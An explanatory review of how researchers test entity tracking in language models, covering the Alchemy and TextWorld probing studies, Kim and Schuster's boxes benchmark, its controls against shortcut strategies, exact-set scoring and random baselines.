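# Boxes-and-objects tests of entity tracking in language models, and their controls against shortcuts

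## The task and the shortcuts it must rule out

Entity tracking means following how the properties or locations of things named in a text change as the text goes on. To test whether language models can do this, researchers give them short artificial texts about boxes. Each text lists which objects are in which boxes, describes a series of moves, additions and removals, and ends with a question about what one box now holds. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a version that later researchers have reused or challenged. A model may reach the right answer without following the changes, so much of the design work goes into ruling out such shortcuts.

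### Why readers need it

Kim and Schuster begin with a recipe. The cook puts eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl, mixes them into a light batter, and then must check that the final batter has no lumps. A reader must notice that the bowl is new to the text and that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same thing. Linguists call this coreference resolution. Entity tracking is the separate task of keeping track of what happens to things, such as the eggs now being in the bowl, mixed with everything else. Sometimes several properties change in quick succession. In an example from *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024), a cook fries sliced onions until they are golden and transfers them to a plate, so the reader must remember both that the onions are cooked and that they have left the pan.

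Following a story requires the same kind of tracking. Toshniwal's *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) uses a plot summary of *The Fellowship of the Ring* in which Bilbo leaves the Shire and passes the Ring to Frodo, which changes the Ring's owner but not yet its location.

Writers leave many such changes unstated. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, imagine a room with a chest that holds only a key. The sentence "You pick up the key" doesn't mention the chest, but it implies that the chest is now empty, so it would make no sense for the person to take an apple out of it in the next sentence. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, include this kind of inference in their account of tracking, in which a reader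 who understands the text knows where things are even when the writer hasn't said so.

Toshniwal gives a definition that covers all these cases. An entity is any person, place, organisation or object in the text. It has attributes, such as its location or its owner, and its state is the full collection of those attributes with their current values. Tracking then amounts to computing a function

f(e, a, {s₁, …, sₜ}) = v

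which takes an entity e, an attribute a and the first t sentences of the text, and returns v, the value of that attribute at that point. What belongs in the state varies from domain to domain. The boxes task keeps it very small: the entity is a box, the only attribute is its contents, and the state is the set of objects inside.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three boxes. Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 contains the apple and the key, and Box 3 contains the brain. Three operations follow, which are sentences that change the state of the boxes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the three types used: "put" adds an object not previously mentioned in the text, "remove" takes an object out of a box, and "move" transfers an object from one box to another.

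| Text so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | book | apple, key | brain |
| Put the bell into Box 1. | book, bell | apple, key | brain |
| Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2. | bell | apple, key, book | brain |
| Remove the apple from Box 2. | bell | key, book | brain |

If B is the set of objects in a box, putting object o into the box changes B to B ∪ {o}, and removing o changes B to B \ {o}. Moving an object removes it from one box and adds it to another. For Box 2, the calculation is ({apple, key} ∪ {book}) \ {apple} = {key, book}.

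Of the three operations in the text, two affect Box 1, two affect Box 2 (the book arrives and the apple leaves), and none affects Box 3. The number of operations affecting a box is a better guide to difficulty than the length of the text. A question about Box 3 is trivial because a model can answer it by copying the initial description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore keeps questions about boxes that no operation affects separate from the rest.

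### The shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that produces right answers from surface features of the text without tracking the state. Kim and Schuster argue that real tracking should hardly depend on wording, so it should work equally well whether the text is about beakers or recipes, and whichever sentence patterns the writer prefers. A shortcut depends on these features and fails when they change.

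The crudest shortcut is to repeat the initial description. For Box 2 this gives "the apple and the key", which is wrong, but for Box 3 it gives "the brain", which is right. The shortcut is more accurate when there are more boxes, because no operation changes more than two of them. With seven boxes and a single operation, it is right about at least five. It can also be right about a box whose contents have changed. If somebody put a coin into Box 3 and then took it out again, "the brain" would still be correct.

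A model could also list every object mentioned near the box. The clauses that name Box 2 also name the apple, the key and the book, so this rule lists all three, which is wrong because the apple is no longer in the box. The same list would have been correct one sentence earlier, because the rule works as long as objects are only added. Even random guessing improves if it draws only on objects from these clauses, and Kim and Schuster compare their models against a random baseline of this kind.

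Some words, such as "empty", can reveal the answer on their own. If the last operation is "Empty Box 2", the box contains nothing, whatever it held before, and a model could ignore the rest of the text. Kim and Schuster noticed this in an older dataset about beakers of coloured liquid, where an instruction to drain the fourth beaker is enough to show that it is empty.

A model can also use general knowledge of what usually goes together. If Box 2 were a bowl and the key were some eggs, a model trained on thousands of recipes could guess that the eggs are in the bowl without following any of the operations. It would be wrong only when the cook did something unusual with the eggs. No comparable association links a key to Box 2.

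The last shortcut on this list needs a similar solved example to copy from. For example, the model might first receive a solved problem in which Box 1 holds a cup, Box 2 a coat and a map, and Box 3 a shoe. Somebody puts a coin into Box 1, moves the cup from Box 1 to Box 2, and removes the coat from Box 2. The answer given for Box 2 is "the map and the cup". This problem matches the main example line by line, so a model can replace the nouns in the solved answer with those in the corresponding positions of the main example. It then produces the correct answer, "the key and the book", just by matching positions.

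Each of these rules is right some of the time, so a model can get a respectable overall score with very little tracking. A subtler rule, that an object is wherever the last clause naming it puts it, would answer every question about the example correctly. Kim and Schuster doubt that anyone can exclude such rules from naturally written material like recipes, so they generate their texts by program, with controls aimed at particular shortcuts. Drożdż and Heilbron object that the resulting texts are closer to a reasoning puzzle, or to a program for the model to execute, than to anything people ordinarily read. If so, a low score may reflect the oddity of the task more than an inability to track, though this objection does much less to explain away high scores.

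### Language models, training and prompts

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that can predict the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to each possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. The units are really tokens, which may be words or parts of words. A fill-in-the-blank question suits such a system well because the researcher can end the text at "Box 2 contains" and have the model continue it.

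The predictions come from a neural network, which consists of many small, connected computing units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and using the model afterwards does not change them. This difference affects how much a test result can show.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each miss the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further using a smaller, chosen collection, which might be general instructions with good responses or thousands of box descriptions with the correct contents filled in. Researchers can also put a few solved problems before the real question in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, which leaves the weights unchanged. Kim and Schuster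 use two such examples, one without operations and one with six, mainly to show the model what form the answer should take.

If a pretrained model does well after seeing two examples, and the examples do not offer a pattern to copy, it most likely acquired the relevant ability in earlier training. If a model does well only after fine-tuning on boxes, the result shows that it can learn the boxes task. Kim and Schuster leave open whether such a model could then track the ingredients in a recipe.

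### Scoring by exact set

The model can write any text in the blank, so researchers need a rule for scoring its answer. Kim and Schuster count an answer as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. They ignore the order of the objects and the presence of "the", and accept either commas or "and" between objects. For Box 2, "the key and the book" and "book, key" are both correct, while "the key" and "the key, the book and the apple" are both wrong.

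Under this strict scoring, a model that handles the book correctly but misses the removal of the apple scores zero on the question, just like a model that ignored both operations. This makes lucky guesses rarer, but it also penalizes errors that have nothing to do with tracking. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* mentions smaller models that didn't follow the format set by the prompt or left some boxes out of their answers.

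### Outputs and internals

The boxes task is a behavioural test, meaning that the researcher looks only at the model's inputs and outputs. Mueller's (2026) lecture slides, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with a program that labels film reviews. It calls "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, so it seems to understand them, but its code is a short list of keywords and their labels. Test sentences such as "I would hate to miss the sequel" would expose this, but only if somebody thought of writing them. Kim and Schuster acknowledge a related limit in their own work. The boxes task requires several abilities besides tracking, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and a difference between two models' scores might come from any of these.

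The alternative is to study the model's internals. As a network processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers. Researchers run the model on many texts for which they know the right answers and save the activations. They then train the probe to predict the answers, keeping the model's own weights frozen, and test it on new texts. The probe is often linear, of the form ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, ŷ is the prediction, and W and b are the numbers the probe learns. The probes that Tang and colleagues trained for the boxes task include a set of 100, one for each possible object, which predict whether that object is in the box in question.

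Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a page of course notes on probing classifiers, explains that a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but does not prove that the model uses it. Toshniwal adds that the probe may have learned to solve the problem itself instead of finding a solution already present in the activations. One remedy is to train the same classifier on a control task with scrambled labels. If it also does well there, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

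Behavioural and mechanistic studies can correct each other. Tang and colleagues describe behavioural results as a source of hypotheses about mechanism, and known mechanisms as a source of test items that nobody had thought to include. But looking inside a model does not by itself rule out shortcuts. If most boxes in a dataset still hold their initial contents, a probe that has picked up only the initial description will score well.

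## Before 2023: the beaker task and why its result was doubted

Researchers wrote programs that tracked objects in small simulated worlds long before they had language models. Terry Winograd's 1971 MIT thesis, which Kim and Schuster name as an inspiration for their boxes, described a program that moved toy blocks around a simulated table in response to typed English commands and answered questions about them. There was no doubt that the program tracked the blocks, because Winograd had written the code for that by hand.

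In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues published bAbI, a collection of toy question-answering tasks for systems that learn from examples. In a typical item, somebody picks up a football and walks to another room, and the system must say where the football is. A year later Reginald Long, Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang released Alchemy, a dataset of instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing seven beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers wanted systems to translate the instructions into formal commands, but they also recorded the contents of every beaker after every instruction, so others could use the texts to study tracking.

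### Two small worlds

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot represent meaning, because it never has access to the world that the text describes. Li and colleagues responded with experiments in 2021, in the paper with the chest and the key. They examined the internals of two fairly small models, BART (139 million weights) and T5 (220 million). Both have an encoder, which turns the input text into activations, and a decoder, which writes new text from them.

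For Alchemy, the researchers put a description of the seven beakers before the instructions, always in the same form (for example, "the first beaker has 2 green"), and fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction. They used 3,657 instruction sequences for training and 245 for evaluation. The models did not receive the record of what the beakers held afterwards. In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explained why this training might still teach a model to track the beakers' contents. The instructions never ask for anything impossible, such as emptying an empty beaker, so a model that tracks the contents can better predict the next instruction.

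The second world came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. A player walks between rooms, opens doors and moves objects, and the game describes what happens. The models were trained on 4,000 playthroughs of 79 game worlds and tested on 500 playthroughs of nine others. Some facts about a game world are unknown because the player may not have explored every room.

### Reading the state from the activations

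In an example from Li and colleagues' slides, a description of the third beaker as holding 4 units of blue liquid is followed by an instruction to drain 2. To test whether the activations reflect the 2 units that remain, they run the whole text through the frozen encoder and average the activations over the words that first describe the third beaker, which gives a list of numbers, h. The encoder processes text in both directions, so the activations at these early words can carry information from later instructions.

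They also write each possible answer as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", and run it through the same encoder to get another list, e. The probe chooses the answer with the highest score

e · (Wh + b)

where W and b are the only numbers that the probe learns. The researchers kept it linear so that it would be too weak to work out the effects of the instructions itself. The TextWorld probe is similar, but it averages over every mention of an object and labels each fact about it true, false or unknown.

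The table gives the percentage of beakers or game entities that the probe got entirely right, and the percentage of texts in which it got every entity right.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
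| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Rule: most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are baselines that use no language model. Li and colleagues themselves reported that a rule that ignores every instruction gets 62.7% of the beakers right. They based their case on the probe's lead of 12 or 13 points over this rule. That lead came mainly from pretraining, since T5 scored almost as well without fine-tuning, while a network with random weights scored only about two points above the rule.

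They then tested which words' activations held the information. In Alchemy, they trained separate probes on single words of the initial description. Probes on words describing the beaker in question did best, especially those on its colour word, while probes on words describing another beaker barely beat the most-frequent-state rule. The TextWorld results were less clear. Probes that read an object's last mention did slightly better than probes that read its first (97.6% against 95.9% for T5), which fits the idea that the activations reflect updates during the story. But T5's score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% when probes read an object's state from mentions of a different object.

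### Editing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations and looked at what the decoder wrote. They took two texts with the same initial description, one that ended by emptying the first beaker and one that ended by emptying the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text.

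No real text had produced this mixture, but if the activations represent the state, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and write an instruction that is possible in both situations. With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's instructions were possible in both, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited activations of the two texts. For BART, 57.7% were, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. These experiments used instructions generated from templates, so that a program could check whether each new instruction was possible.

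### The reanalysis of Alchemy

Kim and Schuster obtained model outputs from Belinda Li and re-tallied the Alchemy results by what had happened to each beaker. In one of their examples, which contains all the relevant cases, three beakers hold 1 green, 2 red and 3 red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first, then mix.

| Beaker | At the start | At the end | What happened |
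|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 green | 4 brown | changed, not empty |
| Second | 2 red | 2 red | unchanged |
| Third | 3 red | empty | emptied |

A model can get the second beaker right by copying the description, and it may be able to infer the third from the instruction to pour alone. Only the first beaker requires the model to combine the initial contents with the instructions.

In the real dataset, each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and the researchers probed all seven after every instruction. As a result, 62.7% of the probed states were identical to the initial state, the same figure as for the no-change rule. Empty beakers made up 32.4% of the final states, but some had been empty from the start. To avoid counting those twice, Kim and Schuster added only the beakers that had held liquid at first, which were 24.9% of all states. Together, the trivial cases make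 up 87.6%, leaving 12.4% that test tracking.

The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others. Weighting the two rates by their shares gives back the overall score:

0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% = 76.0% + 0.4% = 76.4%

This is slightly above the published 75.0% for BART and 75.5% for T5. Kim and Schuster don't specify which model's outputs they used, and the gap is too large to be due to rounding, but it doesn't affect the argument. Nearly all the score comes from trivial cases. A rule that recognised every emptied beaker and otherwise repeated the initial description would score 87.6%, about 12 points more than the probe.

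An error analysis in the appendix of the 2021 paper shows much the same pattern. For BART, the probe was wrong on 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. Every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial state (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). The error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. Li and colleagues concluded that most errors came from the effects of actions and that the probe predicted "empty" too often, but they did not separate emptied beakers from other changed ones. Emptied beakers could account for all of the probe's success on changed beakers. By a rough calculation, the probe was right about 55.4% of the changed beakers, which is about 21% of all beakers, and emptied beakers make up 24.9% of all beakers.

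### TextWorld and the editing experiment

The TextWorld scores are much higher, but Kim and Schuster point out that many of the facts were the same in every game. The chest of drawers, for instance, is always in the bedroom, so a probe can learn this in training and ignore the text. Even among the facts that did vary, some answers were far more common than others. Always giving the most common answer from the training data was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the probe. This may also help explain why reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the scores so little, since a probe that had learned the usual layout of the games would hardly need a mention of the right object.

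Still, the probe beats this baseline, avoiding nearly three quarters of its errors if the two figures count facts in the same way. Some of that improvement presumably comes from information about events in the game, but a single overall score can't show whether it came from combining several events or from reading one sentence such as "You close the chest".

Kim and Schuster also object that the activations transplanted in the editing experiment always came from a text in which somebody drained a beaker completely. The result therefore shows that the word "drain" affected the activations for that beaker's description, which in turn affected the next instruction, but not that the activations contain the beaker's full state. To show that, Kim and Schuster would want the same experiment with operations that don't by themselves reveal the beaker's final state, which might include draining 2 units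 from a beaker that holds 4.

This is a fair limit on the conclusion, but the encoding of the correct beaker's description still reflected the effect of the instruction, and the decoder used that information. A model that only repeated initial descriptions would not behave this way.

### How much the reanalysis establishes

The label "trivial" slightly overstates the critics' case. In the example above, the instruction says to pour out "the last red beaker", and a reader needs the description to know that this is the third beaker. Kim and Schuster claim only that the initial state is often irrelevant for emptied beakers, so part of the 24.9% may require some tracking.

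The remaining 12.4% also test more than tracking. To get the first beaker right, a model must add 1 and 3 and know that mixing red and green gives brown in this world. Kim and Schuster list arithmetic and colour mixing among the demands that their boxes remove. A model might follow the liquid correctly and still fail at either. But the BART errors don't look like mistakes in arithmetic or colour mixing, since the probe's wrong predictions were always either the beaker's initial contents or an empty beaker.

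The probe may have missed information that the model encodes. Li and colleagues searched for Alchemy states only in the initial descriptions, but information about a later change could be encoded at the instruction that caused it. For the boxes task, Tang and colleagues later trained probes at the box's mention in each operation. The information may also be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. The same test on a randomly initialised model gave 0%. However, a decoder is powerful enough to do some of the tracking itself, and the paper does not break down the decoder's score by type of beaker.

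Toshniwal had tested the model's predictions in 2022, before the reanalysis. In each of 100 test cases, the fine-tuned BART chose among 100 candidate next instructions, only some of which were possible given the contents of the beakers. It chose a possible one 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. Toshniwal concluded that even if the model had learned the state, it probably did not use it to predict the next instruction.

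That is hard to reconcile with the editing experiment, where 96.2% of the instructions that BART wrote after an unedited text were possible. The difference may arise because the editing experiment used a BART fine-tuned on template text, and because each passage ended with a beaker being emptied, which is the easiest change to respond to.

Toshniwal also trained BART on the true states alongside the instructions. The best version got 92.2% of beakers right and chose a possible instruction 70% of the time. If the evaluation texts had the same mix of beakers as in the reanalysis, trivial cases could account for at most 87.6 percentage points of that score, so the model must have been right on at least 37% of the non-trivial ones. A model of this size can therefore learn to do much better on non-trivial beakers when its training includes the true states. *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations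 in Neural Language Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, reports that in some cases 500 state annotations improved the coherence of model-written text as much as 1,000 to 9,000 extra training examples did.

None of this supports the original claim about models trained on text alone. A model that copies descriptions and detects when beakers become empty would be expected to get a similar Alchemy score, so the score is not good evidence of tracking. The 3.1% does not prove that BART and T5 were unable to track either, because the hard cases require more than tracking and the probe was narrow.

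### Later comments from the 2021 authors

No direct reply to the reanalysis has turned up. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, cite the two papers side by side, one for finding that large models learn to solve tracking problems and the other for finding that models encode state in their activations. Their experiments use a different task, in which a model must work out the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Repeating the initial order would rarely be correct, because five objects shuffled at random have only a 1 in 120 chance of returning to it.

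The closest thing to a response is Andreas's 2024 talk. He repeated the accuracy of 75% to 76% and added that assuming no change already gives 63%. Someone in the audience asked how he knew that the probe detects a particular state and not something that tends to occur with it. In his answer, Andreas raised the deeper question of whether the probe only detects what the text has said about an object, and said it probably does. He suggested that in these experiments the model mostly keeps the most recent text about each object and what that text implies. But he maintained that this information is structured, tied to particular words and used by the model. A model that kept only the latest instruction about each beaker could usually identify the empty ones, but it could not determine that the first beaker in the example holds 4 brown.

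Kim and Schuster left open whether the low score on non-trivial cases came from the set-up or from a real lack of ability. To find out, they drew up four requirements for a better test and replaced the beakers with boxes.

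## 2023: How the boxes benchmark is built and what each control blocks

Kim and Schuster published their benchmark in July 2023 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A program generates each situation, its description in English and the correct answers.

### Generating a scenario

The program starts from a world, which Kim and Schuster define by four settings:

W = (O, n, m, e)

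The dataset uses a set O of 100 object names and seven boxes (n = 7). Each box can hold at most three objects (m = 3), and the expected number in each box at the start is two (e = 2). The names come from a list of word frequencies in the British National Corpus and are fairly common nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain".

To create the initial state, the program puts a random number of objects in each box. The paper gives the expected number but not the distribution. Tang and colleagues, who later built modified versions of the dataset, used a Poisson distribution. If the 2023 program did the same with an average of 2, about 14% of boxes would start empty, or roughly one in each scenario. Anyone rebuilding the dataset would also have to decide how to handle draws above three. Replacing them all with three would lower the average to about 1.8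 objects per box.

The program then chooses 12 operations, one after another. It tracks the current state and chooses only operations that are possible in it, so it never removes an object from an empty box or adds a fourth object to a full one. One operation can affect several objects, as in "Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3". Fixed templates turn the initial state and the operations into English sentences, which together make up a scenario. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios.

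The table follows Box 6 through one of their examples. At the end, the correct answer is the guitar and the knife.

| Text so far | Box 6 contains | Operations affecting Box 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial description | glass, knife | 0 |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4. | knife | 1 |
| Put the gift into Box 5. | knife | 1 |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. | knife, guitar | 2 |
| Put the milk into Box 4. | knife, guitar | 2 |
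| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. | knife, guitar | 2 |

The program generates a question about each of the 7 boxes before the first operation and after each of the 12 operations, so each scenario produces 7 × (12 + 1) = 91 questions. Each question comes with only the text up to that stage. For the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers used 990 scenarios for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing, which gives 90,090, 20,020 and 90,090 questions. They kept all 91 questions about a scenario in the same set. Otherwise a model could train on a question about Box 6 after five operations and then be tested on almost the same text.

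Most people couldn't keep track of seven boxes and 12 operations in their heads. Kim and Schuster anticipate the objection that the task demands superhuman tracking. They reply that the models they test can look back at any earlier word, so the fair comparison is with a person who can reread the text after seeing the question. They had no trouble with the task under these conditions, but they did not formally test other people.

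### The four requirements

Each of Kim and Schuster's requirements excludes a kind of shortcut that they had found, or suspected, in earlier tests.

| Requirement | Control | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The states in question must not follow patterns that are likely in pretraining text | Objects go into arbitrary numbered boxes | Guessing from general knowledge |
| No word or phrase may reveal a box's state by itself | There is no operation that empties a box outright | Relying on a word such as "drain" |
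| Any solved examples or training data must share few words with the test items | AltForms uses different object names and phrases | Linking particular words to particular answers |
| Filling in the slots of a fixed template must not solve the task | No initial state in the training data has the same "signature" as one in the test data | Copying the pattern of a solved example |

Even when objects are placed in boxes arbitrarily, models are more likely to answer with some words than others. Tang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered "key" in 15% of cases on one of their versions of the task. They attribute this to "contains the key" being a common phrase. The key is no more likely than any other object to be in the box, so such a bias lowers a model's score.

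A box can still become empty in this dataset, but a model has to infer this from the text. In the solved example in Kim and Schuster's prompt, Box 4 starts with only a bill, and somebody removes it. To infer that the box is now empty, a model must also use the earlier information that the bill was the only thing in it. Some sentences do reveal part of the answer. After "Put the milk into Box 4", the milk is in Box 4, whatever was there before. The exact-set scoring rule limits the value of this clue, because the model must also name everything else in the box.

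The base version leaves one strong cue. The text to complete begins with "Box 6 contains", and the clause about Box 6 in the initial description usually begins with the same words. A model that has learned to repeat what followed a phrase earlier will give the box's initial contents, which is the right answer for any box that no operation has affected. Tang and colleagues changed the initial description to sentences such as "The apple is in Box 1" partly to prevent this.

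### Signatures

A signature lists the number of objects in each box at the start, in order. If the first box contains two objects and the other six contain one each, the signature is 2111111. Two scenarios with the same signature have initial descriptions that differ only in their nouns, so a model could use one as a template for the other. Kim and Schuster therefore kept every signature used in training out of the evaluation data.

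Each of the seven digits can be anything from 0 to 3, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible signatures. The 990 training scenarios and 990 test scenarios form 980,100 pairs. If every signature were equally likely, about 60 of those pairs would match by chance. The real number would be higher because some signatures are more common than others.

The signature check compares whole initial states, but each question concerns only one box. In the base version, the clauses that name a box contain everything needed to work out its contents. The signatures 2111111 and 2111113 count as different, even though they match for the first box. If the operations on that box also follow the same pattern, a model can ignore the rest of the text and fill in a much smaller template. The signature check does not prevent this, so Kim and Schuster also vary the wording and the number of operations between training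 and test.

### AltForms, Vocab and NumOps

In the base version, the solved examples use the same sentence patterns as the test items, so it does not meet the requirement that the two share little vocabulary. AltForms keeps the test items unchanged and rewrites the solved examples, replacing numbered boxes with lettered containers and giving the objects more unusual names, such as "biscotti" and "tetrapod".

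| | Test items | Solved examples in AltForms |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Box 1 contains the guitar. | The pomelo is in Container A. |
| Put | Put the guitar into Box 1. | Place the pomelo inside Container A. |
| Remove | Remove the guitar from Box 1. | Take the pomelo out of Container A. |
| Move | Move the guitar from Box 1 to Box 3. | Pick up the pomelo in Container A and place it into Container C. |

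A model could learn from the solved examples that an object between "Remove the" and "from" should not appear in the answer. In AltForms, the solved examples contain no such phrase, so the model has to know already what "remove" means. According to Kim and Schuster, the two sets of descriptions share no words except "the" and "into". However, the containers in their appendix prompt include a machine and a bill, and both nouns also appear in the standard prompt. These two nouns are unlikely to teach a model how to track boxes, but a new version should replace them.

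In the fine-tuning experiments, the training set uses the AltForms wording and the test set uses the standard wording. This changes both the object names and the phrasing, so either could cause a drop in accuracy. The Vocab split changes only the names. Its training texts use rare ones, such as "pomelo", "furby" and "Flav-R-Straw", none of which appear in the British National Corpus, and its test texts use the original 100. A model that has only learned what happens to particular objects will fail on the new ones. But a model can still do well on Vocab, though not on AltForms, by learning what happens to whatever noun follows "Remove the".

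NumOps instead varies the length of the scenarios, which stop after two operations in training but continue to 12 in the test. At most two operations affect any box in training, so the model can't memorise the typical results of longer sequences. To do well on the later test questions, it must repeatedly apply what it has learned about one or two operations.

The shorter scenarios also provide less training data. With three stages instead of 13, the 990 training scenarios produce 990 × 7 × 3 = 20,790 questions, less than a quarter of the usual 90,090. A lower score on NumOps may partly reflect this smaller training set. To separate the two causes, researchers could train another model on 20,790 questions taken from scenarios of every length. Kim and Schuster also combine AltForms with NumOps, so the model must handle new names, new phrases and longer sequences together.

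### MoveContents and AmbiRef

In the base version, every operation names the objects it affects. Kim and Schuster made two other versions in which understanding some operations requires knowing what is currently in the box.

MoveContents adds an operation that moves everything in one box to another. In the paper's example, Box 2 initially contains the tea and Box 6 is empty. One operation is "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", and a later one moves the letter from Box 0 to Box 6. Box 6 now contains the letter and the tea, but no operation mentions the tea. To find it, a model has to work out what was in Box 2 when its contents were moved. The initial description is enough here, but if earlier operations had changed Box 2, the model would need to account for them too, even though the question is about Box 6.

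The new operation also brings back a shortcut that the base version avoids. Moving the contents of Box 2 empties the box whatever it held, just as draining a beaker does. If nothing has entered Box 2 since then, a model can answer a question about it from just the sentence describing the move. A careful analysis of this version would therefore separate questions about the box that received the contents from those about the box that lost them.

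AmbiRef describes objects by size or colour, so that a scenario can contain several objects of the same kind. In one example, a red guitar is in Box 0 and a blue guitar is in Box 2. A later instruction, "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6", omits the colour because Box 2 holds only one guitar, and a reader who knows what is in that box can tell which guitar is meant. Later, "the flower" moves from Box 0 to Box 6, and the only flower in Box 0 is green. The correct answer for Box 6 is the blue guitar and the green flower.

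A model that repeats the noun from the operation misses the colour, and a model that looks for a guitar anywhere in the text may choose the red one. The task gets harder with more operations because a second guitar may have entered or left the box, and whether the text needs an adjective depends on which guitars are in the box at that point.

Anyone rebuilding these versions can probably use the same settings as for the base version. *Box Dataset*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, has separate directories for the versions, and all their names include "exp2" and "max3", which match e = 2 and m = 3.

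Without such operations, two simple strategies still work in the base version. One is the last-mention rule. The other is global removal, which suppresses a removed object regardless of its box and works because no two objects in a scenario share a name.

### The strong random baseline

Kim and Schuster's random baseline collects all the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box and picks between zero and three of them at random. They call it strong because it picks from a short list instead of from every object in the text.

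Suppose there are four candidates, the correct answer consists of two of them, and the baseline is equally likely to name zero, one, two or three objects. It names two objects with probability 1/4. There are six ways to choose two objects from four, and only one is correct, so its chance of success is

1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4%.

With c candidates, where c is at least three, and k objects in the correct answer, the chance is 1/4 × 1/C(c, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from c. For Box 6 in the earlier table, the candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar, and two of them are correct, so the chance is 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%. A baseline that chose from all 13 objects mentioned in the text would have a chance of 1/4 × 1/78, or about 0.3%.

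When the list of candidates is long, the baseline does best on empty boxes. There is only one way to name no objects, so its chance of being right is 1/4 no matter how many objects have passed through the box. The baseline also does well on boxes that no operation has affected, because all the candidates are still in the box and it only has to name the right number of them. Many of these boxes contain fewer than three objects, which leaves even fewer possible answers. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, the same kind of baseline got 41% of questions about unaffected boxes right, compared with 18% after one operation and about 13% after two.

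A model can beat this baseline without tracking anything, by listing every object mentioned near the box. That answer is right whenever objects have only been added to the box. If put, remove and move operations are equally common, about half of all changes to a box are additions. The shortcut would then work on about half of the questions with one operation, far above the baseline's 18%. It would work much less often after two operations, since both would have to be additions and the box holds at most three objects. A lead over the baseline after one operation is therefore weak evidence of tracking, but the shortcut is much less likely to produce a lead after four or five.

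MoveContents creates the opposite problem by making the baseline too weak. In the tea example, the letter is the only object mentioned in a clause with Box 6, so a baseline that follows its definition literally cannot answer correctly, because the tea is not among its candidates. A fairer baseline for this version would also include the objects mentioned with Box 2.

### Why the results are split

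Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the box, with 95% confidence intervals, instead of one overall accuracy. They give two reasons. A question becomes harder with every operation that a model must combine with the initial state. There are also far more questions about boxes with few operations, because each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes.

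To reduce costs, they ran some experiments on 5,012 of the 90,090 test questions. For each number of operations, they looked for 100 states in which at least one box had undergone that many operations. The total is 716 × 7, so they apparently kept the questions about all seven boxes from each selected state. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* used a set of the same size and gives the number of questions in each group. The table also shows its results for Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights.

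| Operations affecting the box | Questions | Random baseline, % correct | Llama 7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,303 | 41.06 | 97.93 |
| 1 | 1,410 | 17.85 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1,083 | 12.70 | 10.53 |
| 3 | 651 | 11.87 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 288 | 10.58 | 3.82 |
| 5 | 142 | 9.16 | 3.52 |
| 6 | 106 | 7.51 | 0.94 |
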